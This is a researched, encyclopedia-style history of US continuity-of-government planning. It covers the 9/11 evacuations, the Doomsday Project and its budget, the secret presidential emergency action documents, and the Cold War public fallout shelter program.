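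Neglect also made the sites less useful. In the 1980s Richard Clarke, then at the State Department, went to the department's building inside Mount Weather for an exercise. On his desk he found pencils that had lain untouched for 20 years and a telephone book in the name of Christian Herter, who had left office as secretary of state in 1961.

### September 11, 2001

The government first put the continuity plans into effect on a large scale after terrorists crashed hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The times in the table come from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks.

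| Time | Minutes after first crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:46 | 0 | The first airliner hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:37 | 51 | Vice President Cheney enters the tunnel to the White House shelter; an airliner hits the Pentagon |
| 9:54 | 68 | Air Force One leaves Florida with President Bush and no fixed destination |
| 9:59 | 73 | The White House asks for continuity of government measures |
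| 10:03 | 77 | United Airlines Flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | 84 to 89 | Cheney authorizes fighters to engage an airliner |
| 10:31 | 105 | That authorization reaches the air defense staff in New York State |

At 9:59, an Air Force officer in the White House joined a Pentagon conference call and requested continuity of government measures and fighter escorts for the president. Almost an hour had passed since the second crash in New York convinced nearly everyone in the White House that this was an attack. A missile from the Soviet Union would have arrived in half that time. The delay was partly because officials did not know how many aircraft were involved or that one was heading for Washington. Nuclear planners had always counted on radar to detect an attack, but on September 11 most agencies learned of the first crash from television.

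The nearest shelter was the most useful. Secret Service agents pulled Cheney from his chair just before 9:36 and had him in the tunnel about a minute later. He stopped there to use a telephone and reached the shelter's conference room about 9:58. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld went out to the Pentagon parking lot to help the injured, then went back into the burning building and stayed there, working from its command center. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, was on his way to Cheyenne Mountain when the order to engage went out, and his staff had passed it down by the time he arrived.

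Bush wanted to return to Washington, but Cheney and the Secret Service talked him out of it. The pilot planned to climb high and fast and then decide where to go. A reporter on the plane, writing in the White House Historical Association's *Remembering September 11, 2001*, noted at 10:55 that it was climbing to 45,000 feet. In the air Bush was safe but badly informed. He told the Commission that he could not reach Rumsfeld for a time and that the line to the White House shelter kept cutting off. He stopped at a base in Louisiana and then went on to Strategic Command's bunker near Omaha, where he finally held an hour-long video conference with Washington. Late in the afternoon he overruled his aides and flew back to Washington.

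The shelter kept Cheney safe, but these weak connections left him wrong about what his own forces were doing. He said he gave the order to engage based on an earlier call with the president, but nobody taking notes beside him recorded that call. An aide suggested that he confirm the order with Bush, which he did at 10:18. The air defense commanders then did not pass the order to the fighters from Langley, in Virginia, because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had their instructions and had already shot down a couple of aircraft. Neither was true. Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to shoot at their own discretion, after their general spoke to the Secret Service, and neither Bush nor Cheney knew about them.

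Congress had less of a plan than the executive branch. Participants recall in TIME's *What Happened on Capitol Hill on 9/11* (2019) that members ran out of the Capitol and that House Majority Leader Richard Armey's bodyguards drove him off with no assigned place to go. The exception was Speaker Dennis Hastert, second in line to the presidency, whose guards lifted him by the arms and drove him to Andrews. A helicopter then took him to Mount Weather. Other leaders gathered on the top floor of the Capitol Police building, argued over whether it was wise to put everyone in one place, and dispersed. Senate Majority Leader Tom Daschle watched television in a consultant's office until he got a call saying he would go to the bunker too and could bring one assistant. ABC News' *Key Leaders Whisked to Secure Sites* (2001) reports that Hastert and seven other leaders ended up there.

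The Commission estimates that Flight 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if its passengers had not fought back. Daschle and several of the others were still in the city then, so the bunker would not have protected them.

The bunker was ready when the leaders arrived. The man in charge was calm and prepared, the staff had stocked supplies for a long stay, and one room held a set of the federal laws in case the visitors needed to pass new ones. But the leaders spent several hours watching CNN, and one aide could not recall learning anything from Cheney's telephone briefings that was not already on television. They wanted to go back almost as soon as they arrived. They were cut off from their members, one of whom told Hastert that he was a coward for staying away. When Senator Don Nickles pressed Cheney to let them leave, Cheney answered over the speakerphone, "Don,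 we control the helicopters." The leaders were back at the Capitol by about 7:45 that evening.

Other staff went to Raven Rock. A former Army operations officer writes in The CyberWire that by 2001 missiles had improved so much that the mountain offered no protection from them, though it still served as a backup for the Pentagon's command centers. Its distance from the capital was enough protection against hijacked aircraft.

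Graff says that the plans "just fall apart entirely" on September 11, and blames traffic, the number of officials who were traveling, and the difficulty of keeping people both safe and in touch. That is a fair description of the first two hours, but by the afternoon the helicopters had delivered their passengers and both bunkers were open. The Commission did not judge whether the plans' critics were right, since it examined continuity only as far as it needed to trace the movements of key officials.

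### A standby government

Some of the people who went to the mountains in September stayed, and others later replaced them. On March 1, 2002, the Washington Post reported that senior officials from every Cabinet department had been living underground in rotation at two fortified sites in the East. CBS News' *The Shadow Government* puts their number at 75 or more, and Government Executive's *Career managers, executives staff underground government* (2002) at about 100, mostly career managers. An official told the Associated Press, in a story in the Southeast Missourian, that the number varied between 70 and 150 with the level of threat. Most served for about 90 days, while White House staff served for three or four days. They could not bring their families or tell anyone where they were going.

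This arrangement avoided the problem that had troubled planners since 1955, because a team that could keep essential services going would already be outside Washington if an attack destroyed the city without warning. Families were still excluded, but officials now served a fixed tour and then went home, which is much easier to ask of someone than leaving a spouse behind under attack.

U.S. News & World Report and the Cleveland Plain Dealer had published parts of the story the previous October, but the Federation of American Scientists (2002) remarked that hardly anyone had noticed. People near the sites had noticed a good deal. *Gov't Seeks Safety in Secret Locations* (Woodward, 2002) found that the government would not name the places but that many others were sure they knew them.

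Congressional leaders were surprised that a staff had gone on living underground. Daschle complained that he had known nothing of the arrangement, and Senate Minority Leader Trent Lott said that he had learned of it from the newspaper, although both had been inside Mount Weather on September 11. Hastert's spokesman said that the Speaker had received a full briefing, but CNN (2002) reported that neither Hastert nor Senator Robert Byrd, the next in line after him, had been told. The White House said that it had informed Byrd, but Byrd's office said that nobody had briefed the senator or his staff. The White House then released records showing that two Senate officials had received a briefing and a tour on September 22 and that Byrd had declined one two days later. According to Democracy Now!, the two officials replied that their briefing had not been about the executive branch's plans.

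In CBS News' *White House Casts Light On 'Shadow'*, press secretary Ari Fleischer defended the secrecy by pointing to the Greenbrier. He said too many people had talked about that bunker, and now it was a tourist attraction. Lott agreed that telling senators would amount to telling the world. The secrecy protected the team from an enemy, but it also somewhat weakened the team's authority with everyone else. Byrd could have become president without knowing that a staff was waiting for him, and the survivors of Congress might have had to decide whether officials they had never heard of were entitled to give orders.

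FEMA still runs Mount Weather. FEMA's published budget did not mention the bunker in 1991, but public spending records now list the site separately. In a February 2026 document, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved $3,715,440 for construction and improvements there, from money available between 2025 and 2027. Another version of the same account, in OpenOMB's *Procurement, Construction, and Improvements, FEMA*, lists $7,092,000. Either sum would pay for repairs and perhaps some new equipment, and neither includes salaries or classified work. Less public information is available about Raven Rock, but Graff said in 2017 that both sites were staffed around the clock, every day of the year.

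## The Doomsday Project and the cost of continuity of government

FEMA's spending on Mount Weather is now partly public, but in the 1980s the government hid a much larger continuity budget. On September 14, 1982, President Reagan signed a secret order, National Security Decision Directive 55, titled "Enduring National Leadership." It led to a new National Program Office, whose work officials and reporters came to call the Doomsday Project. Reporters learned more about its finances than about those of any other secret continuity program, though mostly from unnamed officials rather than published accounts.

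### Command for a six-month war

Earlier planners had stocked most of their bunkers for a month or two, but the Doomsday Project was meant to keep civilian and military leaders in command through six months of nuclear war. Roanoke Times' *Doomsday Plan Dead* (1994), a reprint of a New York Times story, explains that planners thought the two sides might exchange small numbers of weapons for weeks or months instead of firing everything within days. Bruce Blair, a former Strategic Air Command officer who had analyzed war plans in the early 1980s, said the country still had to control its remaining nuclear forces at the end of the six months to have leverage over the Soviet Union.

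To manage this, the office spread people and equipment around the country. The Week describes five teams of veteran officials, each able to fill almost every top job in the government. The teams would have gone to separate bunkers and command posts and waited for a presidential successor to arrive. The planners expected an inexperienced, minor Cabinet member who would need a ready-made staff and a seasoned chief of staff such as Donald Rumsfeld or Dick Cheney. In exercises, three groups of 40 to 60 people took turns leading the country from different sites, each for three or four days until an imaginary bomb destroyed it.

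The equipment did not meet the requirement. FEMA contributed a fleet of 300 vehicles, which *Agency preoccupied with doomsday plan* (Lipman and Jaspin, 1993) reports could operate for a month without support. After that, the crews would have had to pump diesel from whatever service stations had survived.

Vice President George H. W. Bush supervised the office. According to a Wikipedia account repeated by The Black Vault, an online archive of released government records, the only oversight came from a committee that Bush chaired. Its members included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the FBI and Attorney General Edwin Meese. Meese also played the presidential successor in a June 1986 exercise. If that account is right, everyone who oversaw the program worked for the executive branch, and some were among its intended users.

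CNN revealed the office in an hour-long report on November 17, 1991. According to Associated Press' *Secret Agency Devises Plan for Post-Attack Government* (1991), CNN said that the office had devised a network of bunkers and shelters and had spent $8 billion on a support system for the president, including communications that could survive a nuclear attack. CNN also said that if all 17 officials in the line of succession were unable to serve, the plan let other people take over, including some who were unelected. Howard Baker, a former White House chief of staff, and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, had at one time been among the possible replacements.

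CNN concluded that the plan was unconstitutional and that officials had kept it from Congress, according to the catalog of IRE, an association of investigative journalists. But The Week lists Baker and Helms as staff waiting to serve a lawful successor, not as possible presidents. That arrangement would be much easier to defend, because presidents can take advice from anyone they like. It would not settle every objection, though, because The Week also quotes a participant in the exercises who recalled a decision not to reconstitute Congress after an attack because "it would be easier to operate without them."

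In April 1994, officials told The New York Times that the project would end on October 1 because nuclear tensions had eased. The Times put the cost at $8 billion over 11 years, the same figure CNN had given in 1991. Spending probably continued after 1991, since the project did, so the Times may have repeated the older number, or both may have used a planned total. Neither story specifies which year's dollars the figure is in.

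### Hiding the budget

The Doomsday Project combined more than 20 "black programs," so highly classified that only a handful of people knew about them. The offices in charge had names unlikely to arouse curiosity, such as the National Program Office and the Pentagon's Defense Mobilization Systems Planning Activity.

*Disaster Agency Focused Mainly on Nuclear War* (Lipman and Jaspin, 1993) reported that FEMA hid its spending on the Doomsday Project in a single line of its yearly budget, marked "submitted under a separate package." Lipman and Jaspin, reporters for the Cox newspapers, added up ten years of this spending and got $1.3 billion. Only 20 members of Congress had the clearance to know what the money paid for. Nearly a third of FEMA's employees worked on the program, three times as many as worked on natural disasters, and most of the disaster specialists knew little or nothing about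 it.

### Twelve dollars to one

Histories of the period often repeat that FEMA spent $12 on nuclear war for every $1 on natural disasters. The claim comes from the same Cox investigation, which the Palm Beach Post published on February 21, 1993, six months after Hurricane Andrew hit South Florida. Lipman and Jaspin took the $1.3 billion for 1982 to 1991 and added nearly $1.6 billion that FEMA had spent on "related national security programs." They compared the total with the $243 million FEMA had spent over the same ten years preparing for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods:

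$$\frac{1{,}300 + 1{,}600}{243} \approx 12$$

The $243 million covers only preparation, and relief after a disaster costs far more. The military's response to hurricanes Andrew and Iniki in 1992 alone cost $654 million, according to *Coping with Catastrophe*, a 1993 study by the National Academy of Public Administration. But near the top of their story, Lipman and Jaspin wrote that the $1 was spent on "responding" to disasters. Shorter versions of the story kept that sentence and cut the dollar figures that would have corrected it. *Aid Agency Linked to Secret Program* (1993), a brief item in the Los Angeles Times, then attributed the whole $12 to the secret program, which accounts for only about $5 of it. The Week's version, which compares preparation with preparation, is closer to the original arithmetic.

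It is also unclear how much of the $1.6 billion was related to continuity of government, because Lipman and Jaspin do not list the related programs. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Use of Civil Defense Funds* (Ferber 1985), testimony from the General Accounting Office, reports that FEMA's civil defense appropriation was $181.4 million in fiscal year 1985 and that the agency asked for $119.1 million for 1986. Ten years at those levels would total $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, so the $1.6 billion may have been largely civil defense. Most civil defense money went to state and local governments and also helped them prepare for natural disasters. If the $1.6 billion was largely civil defense, more than half of the "$12" was public money for protecting the population, and some of it belongs on the other side of the ratio.

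Lipman and Jaspin also wrote that FEMA had spent most of its time and money on the secret program. *HUD Appropriations FY 1986* (1985), a congressional hearing record, puts the cost of FEMA's operating programs at $460 million in 1985. The secret program averaged $130 million a year, a little over a quarter of that. Including the related programs raises the average to $290 million, or 63 percent, so the claim about money holds only if those programs count as part of the secret program.

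### The larger total

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a four-year Brookings Institution study directed by Stephen Schwartz, is the most thorough attempt to price the American nuclear program. In *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, Schwartz (1998) puts the program's cost at nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, and calls this "a floor rather than a ceiling." *Atomic Audit* discusses emergency command posts in a boxed section of its chapter on targeting and controlling the weapons, but Brookings' contents list for the book shows no table devoted to continuity spending.

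The same study counts more than 75 secret presidential emergency facilities. Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* traces that number to *Breaking Cover*, a 1980 memoir by Bill Gulley, a former head of the White House Military Office. The count therefore rests on one official's recollection and predates the National Program Office, and it cannot be converted into a cost.

Garrett Graff, who wrote a book on Raven Rock, estimates that continuity programs cost at least $2 billion a year. Vice reported the figure in 2017 without a breakdown. The estimate is plausible because the Doomsday Project alone cost an average of about $730 million a year, or roughly $2 billion in 2026 dollars, and the mountain bunkers and the president's aircraft add to that.

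The table converts the main figures to 2026 dollars using consumer prices. For sums covering several years, it assumes equal spending each year. The Doomsday Project figure is a range because the $8 billion may already have been in 1994 dollars.

| Figure | What it covers | Price year | In 2026 dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | Doomsday Project, to 1994 | Not stated | $18 billion to $22 billion | Reported (Associated Press, Roanoke Times) |
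| $1.3 billion | FEMA's secret program, 1982–1991 | Apparently each year's own | About $3.8 billion | Reported (Lipman and Jaspin) |
| $1.6 billion | FEMA's related programs, 1982–1991 | Apparently each year's own | About $4.6 billion | Reported (Lipman and Jaspin) |
| $181.4 million | FEMA's civil defense, fiscal 1985 | 1985 | About $560 million | Documented (Ferber) |
| At least $2 billion a year | All continuity programs | Presumably 2017 | About $2.7 billion a year | Estimated (Vice) |
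| $5.5 trillion | All nuclear weapons programs, 1940–1996 | 1996 | About $11.6 trillion | Estimated (Schwartz) |

Adding the rows would count some money twice. The $8 billion may already include FEMA's share, and the nuclear total includes some command posts and communications.

Nobody in the government seems to have a better total. According to Schwartz's *Unaccountable*, President Kennedy asked the Bureau of the Budget in May 1962 to develop a way of compiling what nuclear weapons cost, but it never did. At about that time, the Pentagon created a budget category for strategic forces. It covers bombers, missiles and submarines but leaves out civil defense and most central command and communications programs, where much of the continuity money would be.

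Even with good records, the total cost of continuity of government would be hard to calculate because some equipment also serves other purposes. The Air Force's $13 billion contract for the E-4C comes to over $1 billion a year until 2036. The aircraft will keep a president alive and also transmit orders to nuclear forces, so an accountant could attribute all of that money to continuity or almost none. FEMA had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Ferber found that the agency charged the whole cost of its emergency operating centers to civil defense, although it used them in every kind of emergency. It also counted employees who spent 60 percent of their time on civil defense as working on it full-time.

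Much of the remaining evidence is classified. *Nuclear Security Spending* (Schwartz and Choubey, 2009) counted $52.4 billion in nuclear spending for 2008, excluding classified programs. An earlier Brookings total, for 1998, left out FEMA. Some evidence may also have been destroyed. The FBI released 906 pages on the National Program Office to The Black Vault in 2014, then said any further records it had held were destroyed in 2009.

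### What secrecy did to the work

The Doomsday Project had to connect the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, and its planners found this impossible even in peacetime. "No one knew what anyone else was doing," Blair told The New York Times. People designing one part of the network had trouble learning the technical characteristics of the other parts. CNN reported that officials still could not get the system to work in the winter before the network's broadcast, more than eight years after Reagan signed the directive. U.S. News & World Report also found communications flaws, cost overruns and security problems, according to IRE.

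Large government communications projects often fail even when they aren't secret, and Blair thought this one would have been a bureaucratic nightmare anyway. Secrecy made the faults harder to find and more dangerous to report. In 1987 the Army and the House Armed Services Committee began looking into contract irregularities at the National Program Office. Tom Golden, who worked there and cooperated with them, became the subject of four investigations, which the committee and the Army later determined were retaliation.

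FEMA's unclassified contracts had problems too, but outsiders exposed them faster. From November 1983 to May 1984, FEMA officials let one contractor's bills bypass the staff who were supposed to verify them. A House subcommittee made this public in October 1984.

After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, secrecy limited the use of equipment that did work. The city manager of Homestead had one working telephone in town and asked FEMA for 100 hand-held radios. FEMA sent vans that could exchange encrypted messages with military aircraft on the other side of the world. The vans provided electricity and 36 telephone lines for officials in Miami, but Homestead never got its radios. FEMA had never sent a complete mobile unit to a natural disaster, and most of the employees it assigned to Andrew did not know everything the agency owned.

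*Coping with Catastrophe* praised the vans' ability to link different telephone and radio networks and recommended sending them with the first teams to reach a major disaster. It also proposed moving FEMA's national security planning to the Pentagon. *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, a report from the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's review of government efficiency, describes how badly the agency's disaster and national security staff communicated. During Hurricane Andrew, exhausted disaster staff complained that their national security colleagues had done very little to help, and those colleagues replied that nobody had asked them.

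In November 1992 a FEMA review board blamed part of the problem on classification and recommended cutting the number of positions with security clearances from 1,882 to about 300, but nine months later there were 1,947.

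## Presidential emergency action documents

A successor who reached one of the bunkers would have needed legal powers as well as a staff and a radio. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept presidential emergency action documents ready for that person to sign. These are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress, some proposing laws, written for emergencies in which the government cannot work normally. None has been declassified or leaked, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that collects records about them. Outsiders know the contents mainly from memos, budget papers and the few notes that presidential libraries have released.

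### From draft to signature

The fullest account of the early procedure is the FBI's *Defense Plans Presidential Emergency Action Documents, 1958* (2011), a file of internal memos that runs to 1979. In 1958 officials circulated each draft to the Justice Department and the agencies it affected. Drafts the president approved went into his emergency file. That June a White House aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, told agencies that Eisenhower had approved eight documents but had not bound himself to anything in them.

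The Office of Defense Mobilization then gave each agency that would have to act copies for its headquarters and its relocation site. The FBI attached an analysis to each copy explaining what its staff should do if the president signed. A list of code words, one for each document, came in a sealed envelope that had to be kept in a different safe. After the president signed, a message would go out with the code words. Officials would open the envelope, see which documents the words stood for, and start work. This system let a short message put pages of legal text into effect at many sites, and a thief who stole only the documents could not forge the message.

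Within two weeks after the FBI received its first set, an official at another agency opened the envelope, and the mobilization office had to recall the lists and issue new ones. After that, the FBI collected the documents and the lists at separate times, and its planners advised against carrying both in the same vehicle to its relocation site at Quantico, Virginia. In August 1959 three inspectors came to Quantico, counted the pages of every document and left after 20 minutes.

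More recently the main reviewer has been the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and federal agencies on the law. According to its *FY 2018 Performance Budget*, the office began a review in fiscal year 2012 with the White House counsel and the National Security Council staff to check whether each document reflected current law and suited the emergency it was written for. Withdrawal sheets in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022) list five-page drafts, each made up of a summary, an executive order and comments. The full set is classified secret, but a document becomes unclassified once the president signs it.

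### What the drafts would have done

The FBI's first six documents included a proclamation of unlimited national emergency and an order that would have made other agencies' staff and supplies available to civil defense. Another authorized the detention of enemy aliens. A fourth suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention. It would have let the FBI arrest everyone on its Security Index, a list of people it considered dangerous, search their homes and seize property.

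A draft from September 1958 came close to martial law. It allowed the secretary of defense to keep order in designated areas, set up interim governments and exclude people from military zones. Civilian courts could stay open unless they materially interfered with "military necessity." The FBI's only comment was that nobody should interrupt its work or take control of its staff.

In November 1967 President Johnson ordered a review of the whole set, and the Office of Legal Counsel tried to bring detention under the Emergency Detention Act of 1950. The FBI objected. Its own program needed only one master warrant from the attorney general and allowed 45 days before a hearing, at which the rules of evidence would not apply. The act required individual warrants and a preliminary hearing within 48 hours. The FBI also complained that most of the 10,109 people then on the index would fall outside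 the act. The new drafts based detention on the act and limited any suspension of habeas corpus to particular areas for 30 days, but they defined dangerous people so broadly that the FBI could not tell whether it would have to change its program.

Congress repealed the act in 1971, and in January 1976 the FBI canceled the index that had replaced the old one. When the Justice Department asked about the detention drafts, the FBI said it could no longer readily produce a list of enemy aliens. A president could still have signed the order, but the FBI would have had no ready list of people to arrest.

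According to the Brennan Center, other early documents declared a state of war, authorized censorship of the news and issued a general warrant for searches and seizures. Later presidents prepared for a wider range of emergencies. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Presidential Emergency Action Directives*, a guide to about 7,793 pages of related records, lists immigration, export controls and the Y2K computer problem among their topics.

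The most recent detailed evidence comes from reviews of the documents under President George W. Bush in 2004, 2006 and 2008. His library released about 500 pages and withheld 6,000. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) concludes from the released pages that at least one document covered the takeover of communications networks, and that the administration probably added three new ones. A June 2008 memo mentions a document that lawyers were still revising because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center takes this to be *Boumediene v. Bush*, which that month upheld the right of Guantanamo prisoners to challenge their detention, and infers that a draft suspending habeas corpus was still among the documents. The timing fits, but the memo does not name the case.

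Bush's staff added eight documents, bringing the total from 48 to 56. The Office of Legal Counsel gave the last public count, "approximately 56", in its budget paper for 2018. The office's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* does not mention the documents.

### Standby rules and the censor

A president's order is usually too general for a bank manager or a port official to follow. Agencies therefore wrote standby regulations, which the government collected in the Code of Emergency Federal Regulations. The Treasury's emergency banking rule, for example, would have kept banks open after an attack but stopped customers from withdrawing cash to hoard it. With rules like these written in advance, a regional office could have acted without reaching Washington.

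The standby censorship office, which the press exposed in 1970, was modeled on the Office of Censorship of the Second World War, which opened mail and cables crossing the border and asked newspapers and broadcasters to follow a voluntary code. Theodore Koop, the CBS executive who agreed to run the Cold War office, had worked at the wartime one. But Congress had granted the power to censor foreign mail and cables only for that war, so a new censor would have needed either a new law or a president's claim of constitutional power. Planners had a draft law, the Defense Resources Act, ready to send to the surviving members of Congress to fill such gaps.

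### Where the power would come from

Drafting an order in advance does not give a president the legal authority to issue it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills, because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it. Each emergency document also needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, which would be much easier to establish for some than for others.

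| Draft | Date of evidence | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Call Congress into session at its relocation site | 1961 | The Constitution lets the president convene Congress on "extraordinary Occasions" |
| Suspend the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of orders and rules | 1958 | A 1956 statute allows it after an attack |
| Detain enemy aliens | 1958 | The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, in a declared war or an invasion |
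| Take over communications | 2008 | Section 706 of the Communications Act, mainly in war or under threat of war |
| Suspend habeas corpus | 1958 | Disputed |
| Put the military in charge of civilian areas | 1958 | No clear statute |

The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus in a rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it, but the clause is in the article on Congress. President Lincoln suspended it on his own authority in 1861, and Chief Justice Taney ruled that only Congress could. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and Congress authorized suspension two years later. The 1971 law that repealed the Emergency Detention Act also barred the government from detaining citizens without an act of Congress, so a detention order based on presidential power alone would be even harder to defend. The Brennan Center told Congress that current law would not let a president impose martial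 law.

A president might also claim an inherent power to declare an emergency and act on it. President Roosevelt does not appear to have been claiming such a power when he proclaimed a "limited" national emergency in September 1939, even though the proclamation cited no statute. *Roosevelt's Limited National Emergency* (Fletcher, 2022) bases this finding on the proclamation and the Justice Department study that followed.

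Presidents have less need of these documents now, because declaring a national emergency gives them access to special powers, some very broad, under more than 120 provisions of law. The Brennan Center (2022) has posted the Bush staff's notes on Section 706 of the Communications Act, which list what triggers each power and what it permits. The section was written in the era of telegrams and telephone calls, but a president could argue that "wire communication" now includes the internet, a question no court has decided.

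### Secret preparation and its critics

Preparing drafts in advance saves time when there may be only minutes to act. It also lets lawyers examine drastic measures while nobody is frightened. In the 1968 dispute, for example, the Office of Legal Counsel pressed for court hearings and individual warrants that the FBI wanted to do without, and the FBI might well have prevailed if the dispute had taken place after an attack.

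Showing the drafts to Congress would not sacrifice speed or calm review. Presidents must tell at least some members about covert operations, but they are not required to disclose these documents. The Brennan Center has found no evidence that any president has shown them to the relevant committees. Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to forge an order or prepare for it, but briefing a few cleared legislators would weaken that protection only slightly. Without such a briefing, only the executive branch judges whether a draft is lawful, and courts may not see it until arrests have begun.

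Secrecy also made the documents hard to keep current. In December 1971 the FBI was still storing copies issued in 1962, more than three years after Johnson had approved a new set. The bureau's planners noted that they had not received all the later changes in full.

Several bills would require disclosure to Congress, but none has become law. Senator Edward Markey's REIGN Act died in committee at the end of 2020, according to BillTrack50's *S4279* (2020). Sponsors put its text into the larger Protecting Our Democracy Act, which passed the House in 2021 but not the Senate. In 2024 the Senate Homeland Security Committee kept a disclosure section in its version of the REPUBLIC Act, a bill to limit emergency powers, but the full Senate never passed it. Members of Congress reintroduced the requirement in September 2025 as part of a spending-control bill. A separate bill from Representative Steve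 Cohen was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*.

### The 2007 directive

In May 2007 President Bush issued a directive on government continuity, known as National Security Presidential Directive 51 and Homeland Security Presidential Directive 20. The public text defines a catastrophic emergency as any incident, wherever it happens, that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption to the population, economy or government. It lists eight essential functions, beginning with the survival of constitutional government in all three branches. Agencies must be able to resume essential work at another site within 12 hours and sustain it for 30 days.

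Critics feared that the directive gave the president control of Congress and the courts, because it has the president coordinate a cooperative effort among the branches. The text partly addresses this fear by describing the coordination as a matter of comity, meaning respect between equals, and by requiring officials to follow existing law, including the law of succession. But only the main text and one annex, which sorts agencies into categories, were public, and the other annexes were classified. Representative Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked to read them in a secure room that summer, and the White House refused. In 2016 President Obama replaced the directive with another, whose text the government did not release.

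### Proving that an order is genuine

Survivors would have had to decide whether an order really came from the president. The code words of 1958 partly solved this problem, but they could be stolen, like the codes on nuclear orders. In December 1962 the government withdrew the lists of code words and did not issue new ones. Any later method is presumably classified.

In peacetime anyone can look up a president's order in the Federal Register, and courts must accept the published text. One of the first emergency documents would have suspended the Register and set up another system for filing and publishing orders. Suspending it made sense if the printing plant had been destroyed, but it would have removed the usual way to check an order when people most needed it.

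Even a genuine signature might not settle who was president. Under the succession law, a Cabinet secretary who is acting as president must give way if a speaker of the House or president pro tempore of the Senate becomes available. The surviving members of the House could elect a new speaker, who would have a claim to the presidency. Some constitutional scholars argue that members of Congress should not be in the line of succession. A secretary in one bunker and a speaker in another could each have had a reasonable case, perhaps with no working court to choose between them. Giving each of them a full set of orders to sign would have made the dispute worse.

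Eisenhower tried a different approach with the emergency agencies. In March 1958 he wrote to a small group of mostly private citizens, Koop among them, appointing each to run an agency if war came. The letter gave them authority to take charge once they had satisfied themselves, by whatever means they had, that the emergency was real. They didn't need a message from Washington, but each would have had to persuade strangers that the letter was genuine and still valid, especially after Eisenhower left office in 1961.

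Most of the public would have had to rely on radio or television, including any broadcasts from the Greenbrier's studio. During the Cold War, a familiar face and voice were fairly good evidence of who was speaking, though not of whether that person was lawfully in office. Software can now convincingly imitate a person's face and voice from short recordings.

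## The United States public fallout shelter program

Senior officials had places in mountain bunkers, but most Americans would have had to shelter in the basement or inner corridors of an ordinary building. The federal government built very few shelters. Instead, starting in 1961, it surveyed existing buildings for areas that would block enough fallout radiation, marked them with signs, and stocked them with crackers, water drums and medical kits for a stay of up to two weeks.

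President Kennedy proposed the program to Congress on May 25, 1961. He said civil defense could not guarantee protection from blast or deter an attack, according to GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971). He justified the program by the possibility of an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accidental war, and called it "insurance we trust will never be needed." That July, during a crisis over Berlin, he became the first president to speak to the nation about the need for shelters. Forty manufacturers were soon selling home shelters, but the boom was short. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) cites an estimate of 200,000 home shelters in 1965, or one for every 266 households. Almost everyone else would have depended on the public program.

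### Finding the spaces

More than 600 architecture and engineering firms worked on the shelter survey, which covered 5 million buildings, caves, mines and tunnels, according to a briefing book from the Department of Defense (1963). A public shelter needed a protection factor of at least 40, ten square feet per person, enough ventilation, and room for at least 50 people. About 70 percent of the space the surveyors found was above ground, in the inner cores of multistory buildings.

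Protection factors depend mainly on the weight of material between people and the fallout on the roof and the ground outside. An underground shelter with three feet of earth over it has a factor of 5,000. The basement of a large masonry building has a factor of about 1,000 if none of its walls are exposed, while a similar basement under a two- or three-story building has a factor of about 40.

The federal minimum protection factor for shelters fell from 5,000 in the mid-1950s to 1,000 in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 40 in 1962, partly because of new research and partly because there was little money for better shelters. In July 1962 a panel of presidential science advisers suggested that a minimum of about 50 would make many more spaces available with few additional deaths. Officials chose 40 because surveyors were already sorting buildings into bands of 20 to 39 and 40 to 69.

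The Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense calculated that, of the people who survived the blast and heat of a large attack, 46 percent would also survive the fallout without shelter, 93 percent would with a protection factor of 20, and 97 percent would with a factor of 40. GAO therefore argued that the office should stock the best shelter each area had, whatever its rating. A survey of homes in 26 states and the District of Columbia had found 28 million spaces with factors between 20 and 39, and 1.8 million at 40 or better. The office agreed that weaker shelters would save lives, but it lacked the money to stock even the shelters that met its standard.

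After the survey found a shelter space, the building's owner had to sign a license, and then workers had to put up signs and bring in supplies. In February 1962 Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense for civil defense, predicted that the program would protect nearly all Americans within five years. *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia* (Hammes, 1964) reports that by the end of 1964 the survey had found more than 127 million spaces, but only about 29 million had supplies.

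| Millions of spaces | Found | Licensed | Marked | Stocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 104 | 54 | 54 | 26, some only partly |
| December 1964 | over 127 | – | – | about 29 |
| June 1970 | 195 | 128 | 108 | 103 |

Owners received nothing for the space they gave up. Supplies for 50 people included 175 gallons of water, which weighs nearly three-quarters of a ton. *Civil Defense* (Staats 1977), a later report by the head of GAO, counted almost 230 million spaces but found that about half of the identified shelters had no license, mainly because the owners wanted the room for storage. Many buildings also had no sign. Communities were supposed to have plans showing people which shelter to use, but the civil defense agency had decided not to hand these out in peacetime because people lost them.

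### Too many spaces downtown

In 1971, major cities had 2.5 shelter spaces for each resident, and the rest of the country had fewer than 0.4. The Office of Civil Defense had no authority to build shelters or pay others to build them. It could only label existing buildings as shelters, and most of the heavy masonry buildings were in business districts. Supplies were also uneven, covering 58 percent of the population of major cities and 14 percent of everyone else.

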